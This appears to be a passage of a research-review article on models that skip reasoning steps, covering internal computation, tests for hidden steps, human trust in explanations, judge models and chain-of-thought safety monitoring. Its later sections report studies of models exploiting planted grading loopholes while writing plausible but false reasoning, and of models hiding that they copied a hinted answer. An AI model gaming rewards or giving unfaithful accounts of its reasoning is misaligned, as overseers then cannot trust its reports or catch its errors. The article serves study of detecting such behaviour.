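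Converting every rate to a share of all answers doesn't make the rates comparable, because the studies also define steps differently. A hop is a visit to a new document, so two deductions from one document count as a single hop. For Jiang and colleagues, a step is an item in a summary that another model wrote. In the pens problem, most readers would count the multiplication as one step, so they would say that a model that writes only 17 × 24 = 408 has skipped nothing. Someone teaching long multiplication might also expect to see the partial products, 340 and 68, and count two skipped steps.

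The studies also differ on which steps are required. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* uses the dataset's reference solution, so a model that finds a valid shorter route is labeled as missing hops. Shen and colleagues had experts decide which steps were essential. For the inequalities, the standard was a complete proof, which is far stricter than most users need when they ask for a number.

The judges differ in strictness and in the information they receive. GPT-4o received the reference answer before looking for shortcuts, while the panel in Ren and colleagues did not receive it before looking for hacks. Changing the judge can change the counts. On the hardest question set in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, GPT-4.1-mini gave a different label from the human annotators for more than half of one model's outputs.

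Comparing rates within one study is safer than comparing them across studies, because the labels and the judge stay the same. In one comparison on MATH-500, GPT-4o found shortcuts in 16.4% of the reasoning models' answers and 19.0% of the other models' answers. On a set of visual puzzles, the rates were 52.7% for the reasoning models and 43.1% for the others. To compare rates across studies, researchers would have to apply two labelling schemes to the same outputs and measure how often both flag the same ones.

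## Whether the missing steps were computed inside the model

Labels for skipped reasoning describe only what a model wrote, so they don't show whether it worked out the missing 408 internally. Whether it plausibly did depends partly on how many consecutive steps are missing.

### How much fits into one pass

A transformer's layers run in order, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. To answer the pens problem with only a number, a model has to find the product in one layer and do the subtraction in a later one. Those are only two steps, and large models have dozens of layers. But if a value is ready only at the last layer, no layer is left to use it. When the model writes the value down, the written token enters at the first layer, so the next calculation can use every layer.

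*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in models, describes the main theoretical result. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve inherently serial problems, in which the number of steps that must be done one after another grows with the size of the input.

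Their example is graph connectivity. Suppose a model gets a list of corridors in a building (A to F, F to C, C to K and so on) and has to say whether a visitor can walk from room A to room Z. A model that writes out its steps can list the rooms it has reached and extend the list until Z appears or no new rooms turn up. A model that answers immediately has to do this search within its layers. It can use fewer layers by joining several corridors at once, but the number it needs still grows with the size of the building, so for any given model some buildings are too big.

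The proof relies on a standard assumption from complexity theory. It concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't give the number of rooms at which a particular model starts to fail. A deeper model can also handle longer chains, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of reasoning steps.

Filler tokens don't remove this limit. Filler such as counting before the answer gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but the text is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

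Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns opaque serial depth, a concept from a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, into a measurement for comparing model designs. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation with no readable step. If written tokens count as readable and internal activity does not, the number of layers in an ordinary transformer roughly limits how long this chain can get before the model has to write a token.

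### Steps found inside models

Anthropic's Texas example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas without writing "Texas", comes from a longer study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. The tracing used a simplified copy of the model, so they checked the results by suppressing or replacing features in the real one. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then named the capitals of other states.

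In another example, closer to the pens problem, the model was asked to complete a line of code with the value of (4 + 5) × 3 and gave 27 without writing 9. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but other features, which responded to the form of the expression, led it to multiply 9 by 3 instead.

The hidden step can also be a judgement. One prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests. The model had to choose one more symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis represented inside the model. The original answer therefore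 depended on a diagnosis that the model had not written.

The study also shows in more detail how the model added 36 and 59 by one method while describing another. For the rough estimate, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". For the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues found the same two routes in the conversation where the model claimed to have carried the 1, so it had not switched methods.

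They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. The model learned to add because training rewarded correct sums, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying. Nothing in that training forces the explanation to match the method. The explanation doesn't record how the model got the sum, but its arithmetic is valid, so it is still useful to someone checking the answer.

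These cases show that hidden steps occur, but not how often. The tracing gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

Other methods have given similar results. Pan and colleagues describe experiments on two-step factual questions in which early layers found the middle item (Texas, in the Dallas question) and later layers used it. Many wrong answers occurred because the model found the middle item too late. Researchers corrected some of these answers by copying the activity from a later layer into an earlier one and running the model again, which gave it more layers for the second step. Llama 2 models often found the middle item but then failed to use it, so a model can compute a hidden step that doesn't contribute to its answer.

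### Direct routes from question to answer

A model can also get from Dallas to Austin without first identifying Texas. The two cities often appear together in text, and Lindsey and colleagues found a direct route that operates alongside the two-step route and leads to the same answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might recall that she was born in 1984 and then that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. It might also answer "United States" because her name often appears near those words, or because the United States is a common answer to such questions. To separate these cases, Yang and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared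 together in training text.

According to Pan and colleagues, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when such filtering excluded direct shortcuts. Internal evidence supported this result, showing that models represented the middle item when they reasoned through it and bypassed it on questions prone to shortcuts.

Direct links can also prevent an edit to one of a model's facts from changing the answers that depend on it. If researchers edited a model to place Dallas in Oklahoma and then asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that used the state would answer "Oklahoma City", but one that linked Dallas directly to Austin would still answer "Austin". Pan and colleagues report that these failures often come from neurons that link the first item directly to the last.

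Models can also take shortcuts in arithmetic. In one experiment the survey describes, they calculated as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, even for operations where it does. This worked as long as the problems followed a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the order of the statements.

Researchers can rule out a remembered link most cleanly by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts without writing out any steps. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Success with an invented fact is strong evidence of a hidden step, because no training text could have contained the combined answer. The failures are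 harder to interpret, since a model may store facts from a short fine-tuning run differently from facts that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

### What models get right without writing

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented in 2024. Each compared answers with a chain of thought to direct answers, in models that reasoned only when prompted to. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

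The paper also reports new tests on 14 models. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, as much as 95% of the improvement from writing out steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. When planning was separated from execution, the written steps helped mainly with execution. A reply that states a plan and then jumps to the answer therefore leaves out the part where writing helped most.

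Models can now do much more without writing. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher behind *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, also tested models on randomly generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down. The answer is 2,034. Five of the six operations here form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before: −805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and finally 2,034. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately and got 46.8% of such problems right, or 59.8% when the prompt contained the problem ten times. GPT-4, from 2023, got about 10.5% either way.

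This is some of the best evidence that an answer given without reasoning can come from several hidden steps. A model can't have memorised thousands of random expressions, and it would almost never guess a number like 2,034 correctly. It may have used approximations and last-digit tricks, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59, but those are also calculations.

On the competition problems in the same study, writing out up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning still doubled Opus 4.5's score, from 45% to 90.6%. Greenblatt had to assemble a new collection of problems because the model had probably memorised many past problems from AIME and other well-known sources. It scored 80–90% on those without writing out any reasoning, and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, whereas a model that was working out the answers should do worse on the hard ones.

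Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tests models on chains of facts. One three-step question asks for the motto of the Nth state to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. The model has to get from selenium to 34, then to Kansas, then to "Ad astra per aspera". The answers vary enough across questions that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

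| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four steps, every model scored at or near chance. Filler text made a large difference. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its results are somewhat less certain than the others because Google's service doesn't let users turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but the model might occasionally have reasoned without the service returning the text.

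The failure at four steps seems to come largely from difficulty recalling facts in the middle of a chain, not necessarily from a lack of layers. When Greenblatt put lookup tables for every fact into the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 followed two and three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. Models were also better at adding up several independent facts than at following a chain of the same length, as one would expect if they can do less work in series than in parallel.

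In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed two test questions. The first asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. The second requires an extra lookup after the addition, because it asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 never did.

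All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so the scores probably no longer show the limits of what models can do. But Opus 4.5 did worse on the chains of facts than the older Opus 4, so newer models don't always do better.

### Deleting steps

The measurements above force a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. Another approach is to interfere with written reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a correct GSM8K solution to finish, then deleted some of the steps and compared accuracy.

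In one problem, a weight bench holds 1,000 pounds, and John, who weighs 250 pounds, wants to stay 20% below the limit. In the full solution, 20% is 200 pounds, the safe total is 800, and the bar can hold 800 − 250 = 550. The shortened version keeps only the first calculation and continues "Therefore, the answer is:".

The 13 models' average accuracy over 100 problems fell from 95.2% to 93.0%, but nine of them showed no change. Ministral 3B, one of the smallest, fell from 78% to 63%, and Ministral 8B fell from 96% to 86%. Those two account for 25 of the 29 points lost across the group, so few models had a drop close to the average of 2.2 points.

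Larger models may have done better because they wrote out the missing steps. Aravindan and Kejriwal take the result as a sign that larger models are better at implicit reasoning, but in their own examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the missing steps before answering, while Ministral 3B, given a similar gap, guessed 17. The prompt invited an immediate answer but didn't prevent the models from writing more, so a model could score well without computing the missing steps internally. To test for hidden steps, the researchers would have had to limit the reply to a number.

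The same study also includes a test with wrong steps, which is a useful comparison. In one problem, the researchers changed 42 + 14 = 56 to 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the wrong number and answered 27 instead of 28.

| Model | Change with steps missing | Change with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −15 points | −58 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | −25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | +1 |
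| Average of all 13 | −2.2 | −18.0 |

Gemma and GPT-4o-mini could manage without the deleted steps, but they relied on the steps they were given. The wrong number affected them, which it wouldn't have done if they had ignored the text and worked from the question. Sonnet 4.5 was unaffected, but it may still have used the text, since a model can also notice an error and correct it. Gemini 3 Flash did this openly in one problem, calling the wrong number a typo.

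Replacing a step with an incorrect one is therefore more informative than deleting it, if the model has no room to correct the error. The non-flip rate in the modular arithmetic experiments relies on this.

### Cutting the trace at several points

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, closed the loophole that the deletion test left open by allowing one token for the answer. They used five open models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, on multiple-choice questions. The test has three steps:

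- The model writes its full reasoning.
- The researchers cut the reasoning after 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its tokens. They also include a version with none.
- They put each piece back into the prompt, close the thinking block, and record the probability the model gives to each answer letter.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 30.8% to 42.3% with no reasoning and from 49.0% to 73.1% with all of it. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, it ranged from 40.4% to 50.4% with no reasoning and from 61.1% to 79.4% with all of it.

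Guessing inflates the starting scores on GPQA, because each question has four options and a blind guess is right 25% of the time. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 42.3% corresponds to k = 23%, and 30.8% to k = 8%. That share may include answers the model remembered.

Longer prompts can change a model's answers regardless of their content, so Ballon and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. These are the changes in accuracy compared with no reasoning, across both benchmarks:

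| Text in the thinking block | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own reasoning with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Most of the gain came from the content of the reasoning. This is good evidence against the idea that a reasoning model's answer is typically fixed before the reasoning starts, because if it were, the first row would look like the second.

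The test is less informative about which steps mattered. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the text, where a model tends to state its conclusion, so some of that rise may come from the model copying an answer it has just read. The shuffled text may have helped for the same reason, since it still contains the words of the conclusion.

Reasoning could also make answers worse. On GPQA, 7–11% of answers were right with no reasoning but wrong with full reasoning. Some of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses, which a model can easily replace with wrong answers when it reasons.

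In another experiment, the researchers gave a model partial reasoning that had led a different, usually weaker model to a wrong answer. Given 80% of the faulty reasoning, the second model answered the GPQA question correctly 16–25% of the time if it had to answer at once and 26–50% if it could keep writing. The second model could often recover from the error, but it frequently needed to write more steps to do so.

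### How little reasoning is enough

The same kind of cut can help identify individual answers that didn't come from the reasoning shown. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models in settings with a deliberate loophole. In one mathematics setting, the prompt gave away the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the answer-checking software accepted any negative number.

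Models learned to use the loopholes while still writing normal-looking reasoning. One problem asks how many ways a student can arrange seven books under certain conditions, and the right answer is 48. The model wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, but that product is 96. The model got 48 from the prompt, which contained the answer.

The TRACE test cuts the reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each, and plots the average reward against the percentage of reasoning used. For mathematics, it samples five answers per cut. The score is the area under the curve. Suppose the cuts are at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that takes the answer from the prompt might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.975. A model that needs its reasoning might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of 0.275. A score is suspicious if it is higher than the same model's average score before the training that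 taught it to use the loophole.

To find out which answers depended on the loophole, Wang and colleagues gave the model a wrong hint or checked its answer with the fault repaired. For one small model given mathematics problems with and without the hint, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 against these labels, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. For code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1.

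An early pass shows that the model didn't need the later text to get the reward, but not that it cheated. A model would also get a high score if it remembered the answer, computed it before writing anything, or solved the problem in the first fifth of its reasoning and spent the rest checking. In these experiments, the researchers had planted the loophole and could remove it, but for an ordinary answer, a high score is only a reason to look further.

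TRACE also fails when a model writes no chain of thought, because there is nothing to cut. In one coding experiment, the smallest model learned to exploit the faulty checker without a chain of thought, so the researchers had to leave that model out.

### When confidence in the answer settles

TRACE needs a checker to score the forced answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, look instead at how sure the model is. After each reasoning step, they prompt for the final answer and measure the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

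H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a model gives 359 and 369 a probability of 50% each (treating each number as one token), the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 1% for 359 and 99% for 369, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Low entropy after the first step means the model has nearly settled on an answer before writing most of the steps. As in TRACE, each solution's score is the area under its confidence curve.

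The tests covered three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt gives the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In the second, the answer is hidden in the prompt without comment. In the third, the checker has a fault. For mathematics, it accepts any multiple of 5, so a model could answer 370 to the pens problem and pass. A solution counted as a shortcut if it passed only with the hint or the fault in place.

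These are the F1 scores for detecting shortcuts by Qwen2.5-3B:

| Setting | GPT-4o reading the reasoning | TRACE | Confidence curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
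| Code, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

Both cutting methods worked clearly better than reading the text when the model had learned the shortcut in training. Their advantage was much smaller with the professor's hint, which the model had not been trained to use, and it disappeared for code. This may be because a model without such training treats the hint as one consideration among others and still does some of the work.

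The confidence curve's main advantage over TRACE is speed. For mathematics, it takes 0.35 seconds and TRACE takes 3.82, because TRACE has to generate several answers at each cut. Asking the model to state its confidence worked poorly in most settings.

Early confidence is as ambiguous as an early pass. A capable model should be confident in the correct answer to 17 × 24 − 39 almost at once, but a model can be just as confident in 371, which is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the curve separates shortcuts from genuine solutions on problems where both occurred. Their scores don't apply to a set of easy questions, where genuine solutions would also settle early.

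### Computed, remembered or guessed

When a model gives the same answer without its written steps, it may have computed the answer internally, remembered it or guessed. Testing the model on new problems helps to rule out memory. If a model answers "369" to the pens problem, a tester can change 17 boxes to 19, which makes the answer 417, and then change the other numbers. A model that had only memorised 369 would get the new versions wrong.

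Testing a model on many problems helps rule out lucky guesses. A model that narrows each answer to two candidates and picks one at random has a 50% chance of getting each problem right, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 right in a row. Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to this test because they narrow the candidates in advance. Greenblatt's random arithmetic meets both requirements, so it is more convincing evidence than a high score on old contest problems.

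Success on such a test still doesn't show that the model used the step a reader expects. It might have calculated 17 × 24 − 39 as 400 + 8 − 39, or combined an estimate with a last digit, without ever representing 408. To find out, researchers would have to locate 408 in the model's internal activity, replace it with 418, and see whether the answer changed from 369 to 379. The Texas experiment did this with a fact instead of a number. This method requires access to the model's internals, so someone using a commercial service can only vary the problem and count the right answers.

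## What missing steps mean for trust in step-by-step output

Few users will try 20 variations of a problem to find out whether a model did the multiplication. Most read what it wrote and decide whether to believe the answer. Judge models do much the same when they grade solutions, and so do the people and programs that monitor models for unsafe behaviour.

### Explanations and wrong answers

When a model leaves out a step, users lose a chance to catch a mistake. But in experiments, showing people more reasoning often hasn't helped them reject wrong answers.

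Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer hard two-option questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to judge each one.

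| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues: answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Palod and colleagues: R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
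| Palod and colleagues: argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the Theta experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points when the answers had links and by 4.6 points when they didn't, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

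Seeing R1's full reasoning made people accept more right answers but didn't change how many wrong ones they accepted. The paper's own figures don't support its abstract's claim that reasoning traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness. Only 25 people saw each type of explanation, and each group judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so even the apparent benefit of seeing both sides is uncertain.

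The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of R1's own reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards, so they contained no record of how R1 reached its answers.

People's trust in an AI's recommendation may depend more on whether it shows reasoning than on how much it shows. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants made a decision about each candidate, saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. In the second half of the experiment, they also had a personality rating that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when it showed no reasoning, 81.3% when it showed one line and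 81.7% when it showed three.

Agreeing with the AI isn't always a mistake, but people who saw its reasoning also benefited less from the personality rating. The rating raised their accuracy by 15 to 16 points, compared with 18 for people who didn't see the reasoning. The difference may be partly because the reasoning had already modestly improved their accuracy in the first half.

Explanations can help when they contain something readers can check. One of Theta's questions was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The explanation for the wrong answer, "yes", gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. If the explanation had left out these figures, readers could not have used it to spot the error. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like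 this, and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the gap.

### Noticing what isn't there

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested missing steps directly in *Critical or Compliant?*. They gave 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's verdict and its reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed a step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the model.

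| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) | Missed the error and still relied on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 | – |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 | 13.0% |

About 15% of people reported an error even in sound reasoning, so fewer than 39.4% may have spotted the gap. The question also prompted them to look for errors, which most people reading a chatbot's reply don't do. Confident wording reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, while their trust stayed the same.

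Some participants may have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious to mention. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and in moral reasoning it is hard to say whether those participants would be right. A missing number in a calculation, such as 408, is easier to identify than a missing moral premise, so the detection rates may not apply to arithmetic.

Missing steps were the most common fault when six models wrote their own explanations. The paper reports them in 56–68% of the explanations, but it also gives an overall error rate of 23% for one of the models, GPT-5.2, so the 56–68% may be a share of the faults instead.

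### Reasoning the user never sees

The newest Claude models leave out their thinking text by default. Developers who request it from Anthropic's service get a summary written by a different model, never the raw chain of thought. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also withhold raw chains, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*.

If a product shows no thinking text, its users can't tell whether an answer followed thousands of hidden tokens or none. The developer can check the usage figures, but users depend on the developer to share them. A summary of the thinking doesn't fully solve the problem, because it could leave out 408 even though the model wrote it, or hide the fact that the model skipped a step.

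Asking the model to repeat its internal reasoning may not help, because several recent Claude models may refuse. Users can still ask for a worked solution and check it for errors, but that solution is new text, not a record of the hidden thinking.

### Judge models and right answers

A judge model that grades reasoning has to tell a derivation from a lucky guess. When both reach the same correct answer, only the steps differ, so a judge that overlooks missing steps will pass the guess. This is one way benchmark scores become inflated.

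Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* with 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Every solution ended in the right answer, but they had removed an essential step, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary fact from the question or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. The graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

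All nine models in the study could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. But when a solution was flawed and its final answer was correct, GPT-5 detected the flaw only 51.6% of the time and the older o1 only 25.2%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported a lowest detection rate of 48%, for GPT-5.4. When the final answer was also wrong, every model gave less than full marks at least 97.4% of the time.

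The researchers gave similar tasks to 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, a gap of only about six points. The participants worked only on the easier school problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models' overall scores. The participants were also close to chance at grading solutions with missing steps, which the models graded poorly too.

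Some of these results may reflect a disagreement about how much a solution must show. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but treated it as minor, reasoning that the writer must have done the subtraction "internally". Many teachers might agree. Graders were instructed to penalise "logical leaps", but none of the six worked examples of grading showed a missing step.

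In another problem, Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total. The circular solution wraps the answer, 20 trucks, in invented principles such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation, t + 2t = 60, that does not appear in it. Sun and colleagues treat this as inventing a justification for a flawed solution. However, the solution does include the same condition in words, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60. It shows no calculation, but a reader can confirm the answer from it.

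### Why a right answer hides a gap

Sun and colleagues propose that judge models have an answer-confirmation bias. A judge that can easily solve a problem may work out the answer, see that it matches the one being graded, and then overlook or excuse flaws in the steps. The judges' reasoning while grading often fits this description, but the model that classified this reasoning agreed with a human on only about three-quarters of the labels.

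The researchers tested the role of the answer using flawed solutions that four open models had wrongly passed. They replaced the models' internal activity for the right answer with activity for the right answer plus one, and the models changed their verdicts 52% to 86% of the time. This shows that the answer affects the verdict, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a judge that had not detected the missing step would also change its verdict when given a wrong answer.

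Yeadon and colleagues ran a more convincing test on their physics solutions. They asked judge models to find false steps, and gave them either the true final answer, the solution's wrong answer presented as correct, or no answer. With the wrong answer, the judges reported errors 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. The solutions were the same each time, so presenting the wrong answer as correct did make the judges overlook errors. They may have been deferring to the prompt, though, which is different from trusting an answer they had worked out themselves.

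The effect also worked in reverse. When the prompt gave a wrong answer as the correct one, the rate at which judges reported errors in sound solutions rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in a step before the conclusion, which shows that a judge can identify a specific step as wrong even when every step is correct.

Giving judges the true answer raised their balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed. The improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, the judges found slightly fewer errors, a change that could be chance. Yeadon and colleagues counted false statements but not omissions, so the experiment doesn't measure how well judges find missing steps.

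Models trained to score individual steps also often fail to notice missing ones. Sun and colleagues tested four specialised judges, three of which score steps, and detection of missing steps ranged from 18% to 49%. One possible reason is how developers label the training data. They often have a model continue from each step many times, and score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. If a solution skips 408, a strong model can work it out and still reach 369, so the gap doesn't lower the score.

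A more specific prompt can help models find missing steps. In the moral reasoning study, Park and colleagues also asked models to find the errors. The models found 31% of the missing steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error. With either prompt, they wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they found 90% of the missing steps but also flagged half of the sound explanations, so that prompt would be a poor way to grade anything without further review.

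### Monitoring models for safety

A safety monitor is a person or program that looks for signs that a model is cheating or about to do something harmful. If the model writes no reasoning, the monitor can judge only its actions and answers. If the model writes reasoning but leaves out the step that mattered, the monitor may be worse off, because the text looks complete.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a readable chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. The answer must also depend on the written steps, and the text must include every important cause of the answer. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but are less strict about this because a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its mistakes.

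Barez and colleagues cite, as one of their main pieces of evidence, experiments in which researchers put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Models often switched to that answer and wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and R1 about 39%. When a model didn't acknowledge the hint, it left out the step "I took this from the prompt", and nothing in the remaining text showed that a step was missing. Barez and colleagues note a criticism that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount is still a risk.

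In a sample of 1,000 papers, 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning, either in their methods or to support a claim about safety. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the exact share is uncertain.

Written steps can also be unnecessary. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the thinking steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to math questions. If a model can lose that many steps with little effect, a missing step is weak evidence that something went wrong.

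Others argue that reasoning stays informative when a model can't do the task without it. If a harmful action requires more planning than a model can do internally, the model may have to write out the plan, where a monitor can read it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites a paper whose title states this view, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Korbak and colleagues (2025) propose such monitoring as one layer of oversight and argue for keeping reasoning legible.

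MonitorBench, a later study from 2026 that Yeadon and colleagues also cite, fits this argument. It found that reasoning was harder to monitor when an inserted cue mainly changed the final answer, and easier when an added condition affected the intermediate steps. Copying a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the hint experiments may test models in cases where their written reasoning is least informative.

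These positions are closer than the titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains of thought for monitoring, and supporters of monitoring don't claim that the text records everything. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the two properties. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation, and monitorability is whether a reader can use the text to tell what the model is doing. Suppose an agent in the stockroom writes "the count is 39 short, so I'll change the record to match". That may be an incomplete account of its reasons, but a supervisor can still see what it plans to do and stop it.

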